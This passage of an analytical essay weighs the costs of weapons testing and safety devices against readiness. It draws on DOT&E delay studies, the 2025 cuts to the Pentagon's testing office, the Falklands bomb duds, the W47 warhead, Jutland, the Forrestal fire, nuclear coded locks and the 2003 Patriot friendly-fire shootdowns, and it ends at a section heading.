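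Accepting the hazard did contribute to the loss of a Japanese cruiser at Midway. *Mikuma* kept her Type 93s aboard, and they exploded and did fatal damage when American aircraft hit her. Her sister ship *Mogami* had thrown hers overboard and survived severe damage. Even so, Japan seems to have gained far more from the weapon than it lost, which supports the view that a force can lose more by refusing a dangerous weapon than by learning to handle it. The learning was slow, however. Japanese engineers worked on the oxygen torpedo from the early 1920s until 1935 and had several accidental explosions, while the navy fired live torpedoes at real target ships and trained specialist crews to maintain them.

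## How much time and money weapons testing costs

After its torpedo failures, the US Navy separated the people who tested weapons from the people who designed them. In 1983 Congress did something similar for the whole defence department by creating the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), lawmakers trace that decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. Hegseth cut the office's staff, then in 2026 listed testing among his "blockers". Several studies have tried to measure how much testing holds up weapons programmes.

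### What the tests involve

The most detailed outside account is *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Contractors, laboratories and government engineers first do developmental testing to find out whether a design works and to correct it. Operational testing, with ordinary troops, starts once weapons from the first production batches are available. Testers judge whether a unit can carry out its mission with the weapon (its effectiveness) and whether troops can keep it working safely in the field (its suitability).

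Each armed service runs its own operational tests. DOT&E approves the plans, observes the tests, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress before the department decides on full-rate production. Low-rate production begins earlier, so a service often owns some of the weapons before operational testing starts.

Weapons tests cost little compared with the weapons themselves. A DOT&E review of 78 programmes found that operational testing added 0.65 percent to the cost of acquisition on average, or $65 million on a $10 billion programme. It added more than 1.5 percent in only seven programmes. But most of the money comes from the programme's own budget near the end of development, when little is left. A manager who is already over budget has a strong reason to want a smaller test.

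### Why weapons programmes run late

*Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (Gilmore, 2011) reviewed 67 major programmes that were seriously late or far over budget. Gilmore, who directed DOT&E at the time, separated performance problems that tests revealed from trouble in conducting the tests, such as an unavailable range or faulty instruments. Performance problems contributed to delays in 56 programmes (84 percent), and trouble with the tests in eight (12 percent). Only one programme, an Army battlefield command system, was delayed by the test alone. Its test waited a year because the unit that was supposed to run it had deployed.

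DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined 115 programmes that were at least six months late, out of the 320 then under the office's oversight. Tests had revealed performance problems in 87 of them. Funding, scheduling or management problems affected 72, and manufacturing, software or integration problems affected 61. Problems in conducting the tests contributed to delays in 26 programmes (23 percent, nearly twice the share in 2011), always alongside another cause. The Navy had the most trouble conducting tests, which affected 16 of its 43 late programmes, often because the necessary ships or targets were unavailable. Realistic trials require ships and crews that the fleet also needs for other work.

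DOT&E's update, *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), extends the series to 2017. Of the 39 late Army programmes it lists, 31 had performance problems that tests revealed. Four had problems with the tests themselves, again never as the only cause. One of those four was the command system whose delay Gilmore had blamed entirely on the test. The update also lists a manufacturing, software or integration problem for that system, so classifying the causes of delays evidently took some judgement.

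Testers conducted all these studies, so they were assessing their own field. Inside Defense reported in 2014 that the new analysis could help the office's supporters in Congress, where they expected a fight over its independence. A separate inquiry offers some reassurance. The Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned it in 2011 to look into complaints that testers made excessive demands. His team interviewed senior leaders in both acquisition and testing, and found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, cost or time. Interviews are weaker evidence than case files, but the officials who buy weapons had little reason to favor the testers.

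The definition of delay is a bigger problem. Gilmore measured delay against the most recent published schedule, which already included time for the planned tests, so a year of trials that starts and finishes on time counts as no delay. The studies also attribute delays to the fault rather than to the test that found it. That makes sense if the fault had to be repaired anyway, but a critic could reply that without the test the weapon would have reached troops on time with the fault still in it.

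A late production decision doesn't always delay a weapon. The Air Force's decision on full-rate production of the MQ-9 Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries, and the Army kept buying its PAC-3 Patriot missile for at least 15 years without such a decision. So the studies are good evidence that badly run tests seldom hold up programmes on their own, but they don't measure how much sooner weapons would arrive without testing.

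### Disputes over how much testing is enough

DOT&E oversaw 454 programmes between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO asked officials in the armed services, the people most likely to complain, which programmes they believed had had serious disputes with the office. They named 42, and GAO studied ten of the most significant cases. It judged DOT&E's concerns valid in all ten, though officials still thought some of the tests were excessive. Resolving the dispute had limited effects on cost and schedule in seven of the ten.

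One of the seven was a combat helmet that the Marine Corps wanted urgently. It came about 12 months late, and its costs rose by about $2 million. New test rules contributed to the delay, but so did a manufacturing change that weakened the helmet, which then failed a small-arms test. In another case, testing seems to have sped up deployment. The Army had tried and failed several times to deploy an upgraded database for matching fingerprints and other biometric data. Two military commands then asked DOT&E to oversee a proper test. Programme officials credited the office with helping to get the system into use on schedule.

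In the other three disputes, the testing was expensive or could have caused a long delay. DOT&E wanted the Navy to test the air defences of its new DDG-51 Flight III destroyer on an unmanned ship, because firing supersonic missiles at close range towards a crewed ship would be too dangerous. Preliminary estimates put the extra cost at $320 million to $470 million, of which DOT&E thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. For the F-35 fighter, DOT&E wanted test ranges that could imitate current enemy radars. The defence secretary provided about $491 million for them, although other aircraft and weapons would use the ranges too. The third dispute was over setting off an explosive charge underwater near the Navy's new aircraft carrier, a test that could have delayed the ship's deployment by one to six months.

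The destroyer has since become a better example for critics of testing. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), GAO expects it to reach initial operating capability by the end of fiscal 2027, roughly three years late because of changes in operational test plans. Testing can therefore add little time or money on average but a great deal to a few programs.

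### When a tested weapon overtakes an untested one

Suppose a force can field a new weapon today that works 30 percent of the time. Or it can spend six months testing and repairing the weapon, and then field a version that works 90 percent of the time. It fires *N* shots a month either way. After *t* months, the early weapon has scored 0.3*Nt* hits and the tested one 0.9*N*(*t* − 6). The totals are equal when

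0.3*t* = 0.9(*t* − 6), which gives *t* = 9.

The tested weapon thus makes up a six-month delay within three months of its arrival. In general, if tests take *D* months and raise the success rate from *a* to *b*, the tested weapon catches up *Db*/(*b* − *a*) months after the early weapon arrives. The early weapon has the advantage if the war ends sooner than that or if the first few months decide the outcome.

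These calculations assume that nobody improves the early weapon. Suppose instead that combat experience leads to a complete repair after *R* months, raising its success rate to 90 percent. Compared with a weapon that had a 90 percent success rate from the start, the early weapon loses 0.6*NR* hits before the repair. The tested weapon loses 5.4*N* hits by arriving six months late. The early weapon therefore stays ahead permanently if the repair comes within nine months. The table shows total hits at 100 shots a month.

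| Months since the early weapon arrived | Early, never repaired | Early, repaired at 3 months | Early, repaired at 12 months | Tested for 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 180 | 360 | 180 | 0 |
| 9 | 270 | 630 | 270 | 270 |
| 12 | 360 | 900 | 360 | 540 |
| 24 | 720 | 1,980 | 1,440 | 1,620 |

Fielding a weapon early is clearly better if it can be repaired quickly, but the Mark 14's repairs took 21 months, which would be far over the limit. A partial repair only delays the point at which the tested weapon overtakes the early one. If the early weapon improves to 60 percent after three months and then stays there, this happens after 15 months.

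The example counts only hits, but a failed shot also uses up ammunition and may reveal the crew's position. By month nine, both weapons have scored 270 hits, but the early one has used 900 rounds and the tested one 300. If each failure does 20 percent as much harm as a hit does good, the unrepaired early weapon loses its lead after a little over seven months. If the figure is above about 43 percent, the force would be better off not firing the early weapon at all.

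The example also favours testing because it assumes that the early weapon is faulty, which a commander deciding whether to wait doesn't know. If there is an even chance that the untested weapon already works 90 percent of the time, its expected success rate is 60 percent, and the tested weapon takes 18 months to catch up. Even odds may be about right. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the office rated 89 of 167 systems, or 53 percent, operationally effective over the previous nine years. This is only a rough guide, because a system that misses that rating may still work fairly well.

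### Fixing weapons in use

The case for fielding a weapon early depends on how quickly troops notice faults and someone fixes them. American forces have often fielded weapons early to meet urgent wartime needs, with mixed results.

Spider is a networked system of anti-personnel mines. Its developmental tests concentrated on technical requirements and paid little attention to whether soldiers could operate it. In March 2009, an operational test found it neither effective nor suitable. The Army issued 66 systems that year under an urgent release, but units reported only limited use, so the designers can't have learned much from the early release. Spider passed in November 2012, after software improvements, more training and further tests.

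In tests in 2009 and 2010, a fuze that guides artillery shells by GPS worked 63 percent of the time, against a planned 87 percent. The Army approved a new schedule, ran successful reliability tests and a trial with users, and rushed about 1,300 fuzes to deployed troops in 2013. Troops got the fuze three years before the decision on full-rate production, but only after tests had exposed the main fault and engineers had dealt with it.

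Use in the field reveals faults. The Army deployed the Stryker Mobile Gun System, an armoured vehicle with a 105 mm cannon, before deciding on full-rate production. By 2008 the Pentagon had a list of 23 deficiencies to correct, some of them found during deployment. Fixes arrived gradually, and in 2013 the Army decided not to buy more than the 138 vehicles it already had. Urgent work can also slow the regular programme. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, called delays to a new defence against heat-seeking missiles inevitable because its developers were also working on urgent versions.

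The F-35 shows that fielding a weapon early can achieve little when fixes are slow. The Pentagon halted deliveries of jets with upgraded hardware in July 2023 and resumed them a year later with truncated software. None of the upgraded jets delivered in fiscal 2025 were combat-capable, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office (The Aviationist, *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025*, 2026). DOT&E also found that a newer version of the software was "predominately unusable" for most of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions*, 2026).

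Ukraine's small drones are the best argument for fixing weapons while they are in use. Units and manufacturers there change radio frequencies, antennas and software within weeks as Russian jamming changes. This method suits small drones for three reasons, none of which applied to American submariners in 1942. Pilots usually watch the flight on video and see at once when the link fails, a lost drone costs little, and the people who can modify the next one often work near the front.

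An enemy who adapts also reduces the value of a long test. Suppose that new jamming halves the success rate of any unchanged design every three months. A drone that worked 90 percent of the time when its designers froze the design would work only 22.5 percent of the time after a six-month trial, which is worse than the untested weapon in the earlier example. But designers who repeatedly change a radio and fly the drone are running short tests. Cutting the test in that example from six months to one, with the same improvement, would move the break-even point from nine months to six weeks.

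In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon, including involving testers when officials plan a purchase and testing repeatedly as a design develops. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had not acted on any of them by August 2026.

### The 2025 cuts to the testing office

Hegseth ordered the cuts to DOT&E in May 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his memo, in which he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing weapons deployment. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety.

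The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, had 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January, according to totals from a staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Other accounts start from a higher number, up to 126 authorised posts. DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, not because of staff shortages. DOT&E also removed the GBU-57 bunker-busting bomb from the list. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that all 14 that the Air Force dropped on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 worked as intended.

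The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. Staff feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid legally required tests. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case of this. It may be too early for one to appear, and a smaller testing staff is also less likely to find it.

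The office's annual report of March 2026 contains some poor results:

| Rating | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These numbers are small. If the true rate of effectiveness were still 53 percent, four or fewer out of 11 would occur by chance about one time in five. The fall in suitability is harder to dismiss as chance, which would produce one that large only about 6 percent of the time. The cuts can't explain much of either fall, because the fiscal year ended four months after Hegseth's order and engineers had designed these weapons long before. DOT&E also lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of 28 evaluations, which may be more relevant. One reason it gave for calling some tests inadequate was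 that no operational testing took place before early fielding.

There is little sign yet that cutting testers has sped up weapons programmes. The first 13 DDG-51 Flight III destroyers after the lead ship were 41 months behind schedule in GAO's 2025 review and 55 months behind a year later. GAO blamed problems with hiring and supply chains, and frequent design changes. One shipbuilding programme can't show whether the cuts worked, and a year is a short time to judge them. Congress asked for a report on how the cuts affected testing, but the department had not delivered it by May 2026.

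On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department called this a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security, according to the watchdog group POGO, which found the files still accessible on the same site on 17 August. The reports are the main public source for comparing how well American weapons performed in tests before and after the cuts.

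## Safety devices and procedures that can disable a weapon

A safety device is a part that keeps a weapon from going off at the wrong time or place. A bomb's fuze, for example, stays inert until the bomb has fallen clear of the aircraft. A safety procedure is a rule the crew follows for the same purpose, such as not connecting a rocket's firing circuit until the aircraft is about to take off. The device must also let the weapon fire when someone wants it to. If the device sticks, corrodes or responds to the wrong signal, the weapon is a dud.

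Suppose a weapon with no safety switches works 95 percent of the time. Its designers add two switches to the firing circuit, and each closes 99 times in 100 when the crew wants it to. The weapon now works 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 93 percent, of the time. Suppose also that an accident closes each switch once in 1,000 times. If the two switches fail independently, an accident closes both once in a million times. Each switch therefore blocks about one intended firing in a hundred and makes an accidental explosion a thousand times less likely.

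Most forces would accept that trade-off, but it depends on the switches working as well in battle as in bench tests, and on no single accident being able to close both.

### The always/never problem

Both demands are most extreme for nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, which introduces a documentary on warhead safety, explains that American policymakers wanted weapons that would always work if called upon but never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* excerpts a passage in which Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, writes that the commands in charge of these weapons "have been asked to do the impossible".

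According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), the Pentagon's requirements for each warhead ranked nuclear safety first and operational reliability fourth, after size and weight and the prevention of plutonium contamination. If two requirements conflicted, designers had to protect the higher-ranked one.

Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a classified report from October 1961, describes how engineers tried to make weapons both safe and reliable. They drew arming energy from events that normally happen only in a real attack, such as a missile's acceleration. They stored energy in a form too weak to fire the detonators until other parts converted it. They required at least two independent arming signals, and they designed parts so that a fault would leave the weapon safe. The last principle favours safety over reliability, since every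 such fault produces a dud.

An accident that January had shown how hard it is to design safety devices that distinguish a real attack from a mishap. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb's parachute opened and several of its arming steps took place, because the break-up subjected it to much the same forces as a deliberate drop. A Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch, still in its safe position, had prevented a nuclear explosion.

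### Argentine bombs in the Falklands

In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Argentine pilots flew just above the waves to get under British missiles when they attacked the ships. Many of their bombs hit ships but did not explode.

The main reason was the arming delay. After release, a small vane on the fuze spins in the airflow, and the fuze arms only when the vane has turned for long enough. The delay protects the pilot. An ordinary bomb keeps most of the aircraft's forward speed, so it is almost directly under the aircraft when it lands. A bomb released in level flight at height *h* takes

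*t* = √(2*h*/*g*)

to reach the sea, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 60 feet that is 1.9 seconds, and slightly less if the bomb strikes a ship's side. A fuze that needs three seconds to arm requires a drop from at least 145 feet, and one that needs ten seconds requires about 1,600 feet. Argentina's exact settings are uncertain, but any setting meant for a high release would have produced duds at mast height.

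Britain lost six ships in the Falklands War, four to bombs and two to Exocet missiles. The US Department of the Navy's *Lessons of the Falklands* (1983) counts nine more ships hit by bombs that could have destroyed them but failed to explode. A ship-by-ship tally gives 13 unexploded bombs. If only four of those nine ships had sunk, bombs would have destroyed eight ships instead of four, and the British fleet had few to spare.

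Some of those hits still did damage. On 12 May a bomb went through the hull of the destroyer *Glasgow* without exploding, and the ship needed days of repairs. Another lodged in the frigate *Antelope* and sank her when it went off during an attempt to defuse it. The arming delay also does not explain every failure to explode, because a bomb can pass through a thin hull before an armed fuze has time to act.

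The Department of the Navy credits the pilots for pressing in so close and blames the duds on inattention to fuzing. That is fair to the pilots, but the effects of low flying and fuzing are hard to separate. If the pilots had flown higher, the bombs would have armed, but British missiles would have shot down more of the aircraft. British air defence therefore contributed to the duds by forcing the pilots to fly too low for their fuzes to arm.

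Shortening the delay alone would have exposed the pilots to the blast of their own bombs. The usual solution is to slow the bomb with a parachute or with fins that spring open, which gives the fuze time to arm and the aircraft time to get clear. Argentine naval pilots had some such bombs and used them against the frigate *Ardent* on 21 May. Several exploded, and the ship sank. The duds are strong evidence against using a high-altitude fuze setting at low altitude, but they barely count against arming delays in general.

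### The W47 warhead

The W47 was the warhead of the first Polaris missiles, which American submarines carried from 1960. Its fission trigger, or primary, used high explosive to squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides. Fire or impact might set off the explosive at one point. A primary is "one-point safe" if such an accident produces no significant nuclear yield, which at the time meant no more than the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive. In a test shortly before the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958, the W47's design yielded the equivalent of about 100 tons, roughly 50,000 times that limit.

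The laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed the W47, could not run the further tests it needed to correct the primary, so it added a mechanical safing device. A wire containing boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons, lay folded inside the core and prevented a chain reaction. During arming, a small motor pulled the wire out. Miller and colleagues, who worked at Livermore, write that such devices were not new and that the designers were fully confident in this one.

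In storage the wire became brittle and could snap or jam before the motor had removed all of it. Miller and colleagues report that the mechanism failed to fully arm many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, and that the number of duds grew as the warheads aged. They give no percentage, but other estimates of the share that failed range from half to three-quarters. A Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles, so on those estimates it might have delivered four to eight working warheads. Nobody outside the programme would have noticed, because the missiles were on patrol and appeared ready.

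Repairing the mechanism proved impractical. After testing resumed, Livermore replaced the whole primary with one that met the requirement for one-point safety without any moving parts, and a nuclear test confirmed that the new version worked.

The W47 is the best example of a safety device disabling a major weapon, and it was far more damaging than the one or two percent in the example at the start of this section. But the alternative in 1960 was a warhead that could produce a 100-ton explosion after an accident in port. A strict safety rule and a halt to testing together made the wire necessary. Miller and colleagues were arguing against further limits on nuclear tests, so the example suited their case, but it also embarrassed their own laboratory, which makes it more credible.

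The W52, a warhead for an Army missile, had a similar history. In 1959 two accidents with the type of explosive it used killed six people at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory switched to a less sensitive and somewhat weaker explosive, relying on calculations and non-nuclear experiments because nuclear testing had stopped. The warhead entered service in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested it, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be militarily useful. Within three months the designers had a working version that still used the safer explosive. In both warheads, safety and reliability conflicted while nobody could test the change.

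### Torpedoes that circled back

American submarine torpedoes in the Second World War lacked a safety device to protect the submarine that fired them. If a torpedo's gyroscope or rudder failed, it could run in a circle and come back. Nye (2022), in *Why America's World War II torpedoes were horrible*, counts 24 recorded cases. The submarine got out of the way in 22 of them, but USS Tullibee was sunk in March 1944 and USS Tang that October. Tang fired her last torpedo at a damaged ship in the Formosa Strait, and it curved round and struck her stern. Seventy-eight of her crew died, and nine survived.

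The Mark 14 torpedo armed only after running 450 yards, but this delay did not protect the submarine that fired it from a circular run. Any circle more than about 143 yards across is longer than 450 yards around, so the torpedo was armed by the time it came back. The torpedo that American destroyers used had a mechanism to prevent circling, but the submarines' torpedoes did not.

The value of such a mechanism would have depended on how often it stopped a good torpedo. American submarines fired about 14,700 torpedoes during the war. A mechanism that wrongly stopped one in 100 would have wasted 147 of them, enough to sink about 15 ships at the 1944 rate of ten torpedoes per ship. One that wrongly stopped one in 1,000 would have prevented only one or two sinkings. The Navy lost two submarines and more than 150 men to circling torpedoes, and one of those submarines, Tang, had sunk 24 ships in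 five patrols by the post-war count. A mechanism with the lower error rate would clearly have strengthened the force, while one with the higher rate might have weakened it. Circling torpedoes may also have sunk submarines that vanished without survivors, which would strengthen the case for either mechanism.

### Open magazines at Jutland

At the battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916, three British battlecruisers, *Indefatigable*, *Queen Mary* and *Invincible*, blew up under German fire, killing about 3,300 men. British heavy guns used a smokeless propellant called cordite, packed in silk bags. Men passed the bags from a magazine deep in the ship to a handing room, and a hoist carried them up to the turret. Doors and lidded cases were supposed to keep a turret fire from reaching the magazine.

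The battlecruiser fleet prized rapid fire. To keep the guns supplied, crews in some ships left the magazine doors open, took bags of propellant out of their cases early and stacked them along the route to the guns. A fire in the turret could then spread from bag to bag down to the magazine.

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. After the battle, many officers blamed thin armour for letting shells reach the magazines. Nicholas Lambert argued in 1998 that the armour was a convenient excuse and that careless handling of ammunition had destroyed the ships. John Campbell, who studied the battle hit by hit, put more weight on the cordite, which tended to explode in conditions where German propellant only burned.

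The propellant and handling explanations are compatible, because a turret fire destroys the ship only if flames reach the magazine and the propellant there explodes. The German battlecruisers *Seydlitz* and *Derfflinger* survived fires that burned out turrets at Jutland, but they differed from the British ships in both propellant and handling, so their survival does not show which mattered more.

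The flagship *Lion* is a better comparison, because she used British cordite. Months before Jutland, her chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had restored the old precautions. During the battle a shell wrecked one of her turrets, and the charges outside the magazine later caught fire and killed the men around them. The magazine did not explode. Its crew had shut the doors and begun flooding it on the orders of Francis Harvey, the turret's mortally wounded commander. Harvey's order might have saved the ship even without Grant's precautions, so her survival supports Lambert's argument but does not prove it.

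Grant later said the magazines could supply the guns fast enough under his rules. If he was right, the shortcut saved no time. Rapid fire also achieved little. By Campbell's count, the two battlecruiser squadrons that opened the action hit with about 1.4 percent of their heavy shells, against nearly 4 percent for the German battlecruisers.

### The fire on USS Forrestal

The causes of the fire on the American aircraft carrier *Forrestal* are much less disputed. On 29 July 1967, off Vietnam, a Zuni rocket accidentally fired from a parked fighter as the pilot switched from external to internal power. It crossed the deck and hit another aircraft, which spilled burning fuel. The fire and the explosions that followed killed 134 men and destroyed 21 aircraft.

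Two safeguards should have prevented the launch. A pin in the rocket launcher kept current from reaching the rockets, and a separate rule told crews to leave the launcher's plug disconnected until the aircraft was on the catapult, pointing out to sea. Connecting the plug there slowed aircraft launches, so a committee on the ship, relying on the pin, had let crews connect it while the aircraft were still parked. But crews also routinely removed the pins early to save time. Either safeguard would have stopped the surge of current, but people relaxed each one as if the other were still in place.

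The fire was worse because demand for bombs had made newer ones scarce, and the carrier had just taken on old bombs that tolerated heat poorly. The first exploded after about a minute and a half, while firefighters who expected to have longer were standing next to it.

If connecting the plugs at the catapult delayed each of 100 daily flights by 30 seconds, the delays would total 150 hours, or about six days, over a six-month cruise. Repairs kept *Forrestal* out of service until the following April, about 250 days. Counting only lost time, connecting the plugs earlier would save time overall if it caused a fire like this less than once in 40 cruises. Counting the dead and the aircraft as well makes the acceptable risk much smaller. The 30-second assumption also overstates the delay, since crews could often connect one aircraft while the catapult launched another. *Forrestal* had flown combat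 missions for less than a week before the fire and never returned to the war.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. Sandia National Laboratories recounts that the Eisenhower administration shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies in Europe, while the Kennedy administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use them without the president's consent. In some places, a single American sentry was the only barrier between an allied crew and an armed bomb. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered these locks for the weapons in NATO's hands.

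By 1961 the United States kept many weapons ready to fire within minutes. Sandia Corporation recommended stronger measures against deliberate unauthorised use, and its report considered crews who acted on bad information, saboteurs, a psychotic individual, and a host country's forces seizing the weapons. Pins and warning seals do little to stop someone who means to set the weapon off, but a coded switch inside the warhead could prevent arming. On a missile, the switch could also be linked to a system that destroyed the missile soon after an unauthorised launch.

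Military commanders objected that the codes could delay or prevent a strike. A weapon that works with probability *r* once unlocked works with probability *rc* overall, where *c* is the chance that the code arrives in time. In peacetime *c* may be close to 1, but a surprise attack on headquarters and radio links would lower it just when the weapon was most needed. Sandia Corporation advised judging a lock together with the communications that carried its codes, and warned that an enemy might find a way to use the locks to disable much of the arsenal. For similar reasons, the Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles, which might have to fire when messages could barely get through.

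Commanders could also defeat a lock by making the code trivial. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the codes provided very little protection, though they did not reduce the force's readiness.

There is little public evidence on how locks affected readiness. No president has ordered a locked weapon into use, and the results of exercises are mostly secret. The United States kept locked weapons on alert in Europe for decades, so commanders at least found the delay tolerable in peacetime. Without the locks, those weapons might have had to move into guarded storage, which would have delayed their use far more than entering a code. The objection to locks is strongest for a surprise attack that destroys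 communications, and nobody has tested it under those conditions.

### Matching the safeguard to the weapon's use

A safety device suits a weapon if the condition it responds to is present in nearly every intended shot and absent in nearly every accident. The Argentine fuze needed a minimum time in the air to arm, which a high attack allowed and a low one did not. The bomb at Goldsboro had the opposite fault, because parts of its arming system responded to an accident as they would to an attack. Neither problem required a device to break. A safeguard's performance therefore depends on tactics and handling as well as design, and it needs to be checked again when any of these changes.

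Current American practice partly allows for this. Hall (2017) explains in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that any munition the US services might use in joint operations needs a joint safety review, which covers storage, handling, transport and use throughout the weapon's life. Much of that work happens before engineering development begins. Pilots can change the height of an attack within a day, long after the reviewers have finished, so someone in the unit has to know what height the fuze requires.

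A well-matched safeguard can make a force readier. Sandia Corporation argued in 1961 that safety need not reduce what a weapon can do, and that a safer weapon might be allowed to stand at higher alert. The B28 bomb is an example. Miller and colleagues report that during the testing halt of 1958 to 1961, scientists realised that the bomb's earlier safety tests had not covered the worst case. Strategic Air Command suspended missions in Europe at a time of high tension, and production slowed drastically. Data from an older test let the scientists switch to a safer primary, which put the bomb back in service. Otherwise, it would have stayed under severe restrictions.

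Sometimes the main cost of a safety measure is money. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, examined changes to the Trident submarine missile that would make an accident less likely to scatter plutonium over a populated area. They found that the changes would have only minor effects on operations, especially if each missile carried fewer warheads, but would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests.

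## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles, and in one mode it fires unless a soldier stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. All three men aboard the two aircraft died. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet.

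John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since before it entered service. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence training asked his laboratory how the friendly-fire incidents had become possible. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the share of engagements against friendly aircraft at 18 percent. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting weapons to the people who use them.) Because there were only 11 engagements, the underlying share could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 52 percent.

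### How a battery detects, classifies and fires

*Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army handbook, describes a battery as one radar, a truck-mounted control station, and eight launchers. Each launcher carries four of the older PAC-2 missiles or 16 of the smaller PAC-3s. Two soldiers sit in the control station. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries, and its senior operator is called the tactical director.

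An engagement goes through five steps:

1. The radar detects an object and tracks it.
2. The computer classifies the object, mainly by how it flies, as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radars).
3. The system identifies it as friendly, hostile or unknown. One input is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code.
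4. The crew or the computer decides to fire, and the computer sends a launch command.
5. The radar and computer steer the missile close to the target, and the missile's own seeker takes over. A PAC-2 explodes near the target, while a PAC-3 has to hit it.

An error in the second step can determine everything that follows. In 2003 Patriot crews had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could shoot at ballistic missiles and defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Once the computer had labelled a jet as a missile, the crew had permission to fire and very little time to decide.

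Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode a soldier is in the loop and must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the soldier is only on the loop, supervising the system. In either mode the crew can abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it gives operators few points at which they can influence the computer's reasoning without switching the automation off.

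### Logic borrowed from Safeguard

Hawley asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the rules for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said his colleagues had adapted them from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Letting a computer fight that battle was sensible, because almost nothing friendly flies at that altitude and a commander would accept nearly any risk of a wasted shot.

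Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly jets climb, turn and descend amid enemy fire. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning that they handle ordinary cases well but ambiguous ones unreliably. His early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use that mode. The designers had kept the mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

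The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's attitude. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for a person to work through each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army came home full of confidence, used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but the warning had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

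The risk had also shown up in exercises. UPI (2003) reports that in a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, when friendly jets strayed into missile zones with IFF and radio jammed, Patriot batteries "fired on" them half the time. With IFF working again, the figure fell to 6 percent. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to the same article, crews were under "weapons hold", an order that let them fire only in self-defence or on specific instruction, and they never fired on an allied aircraft. This suggests that strict firing rules can make up for some of the software's weakness, although Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in that war too.

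### The Tornado

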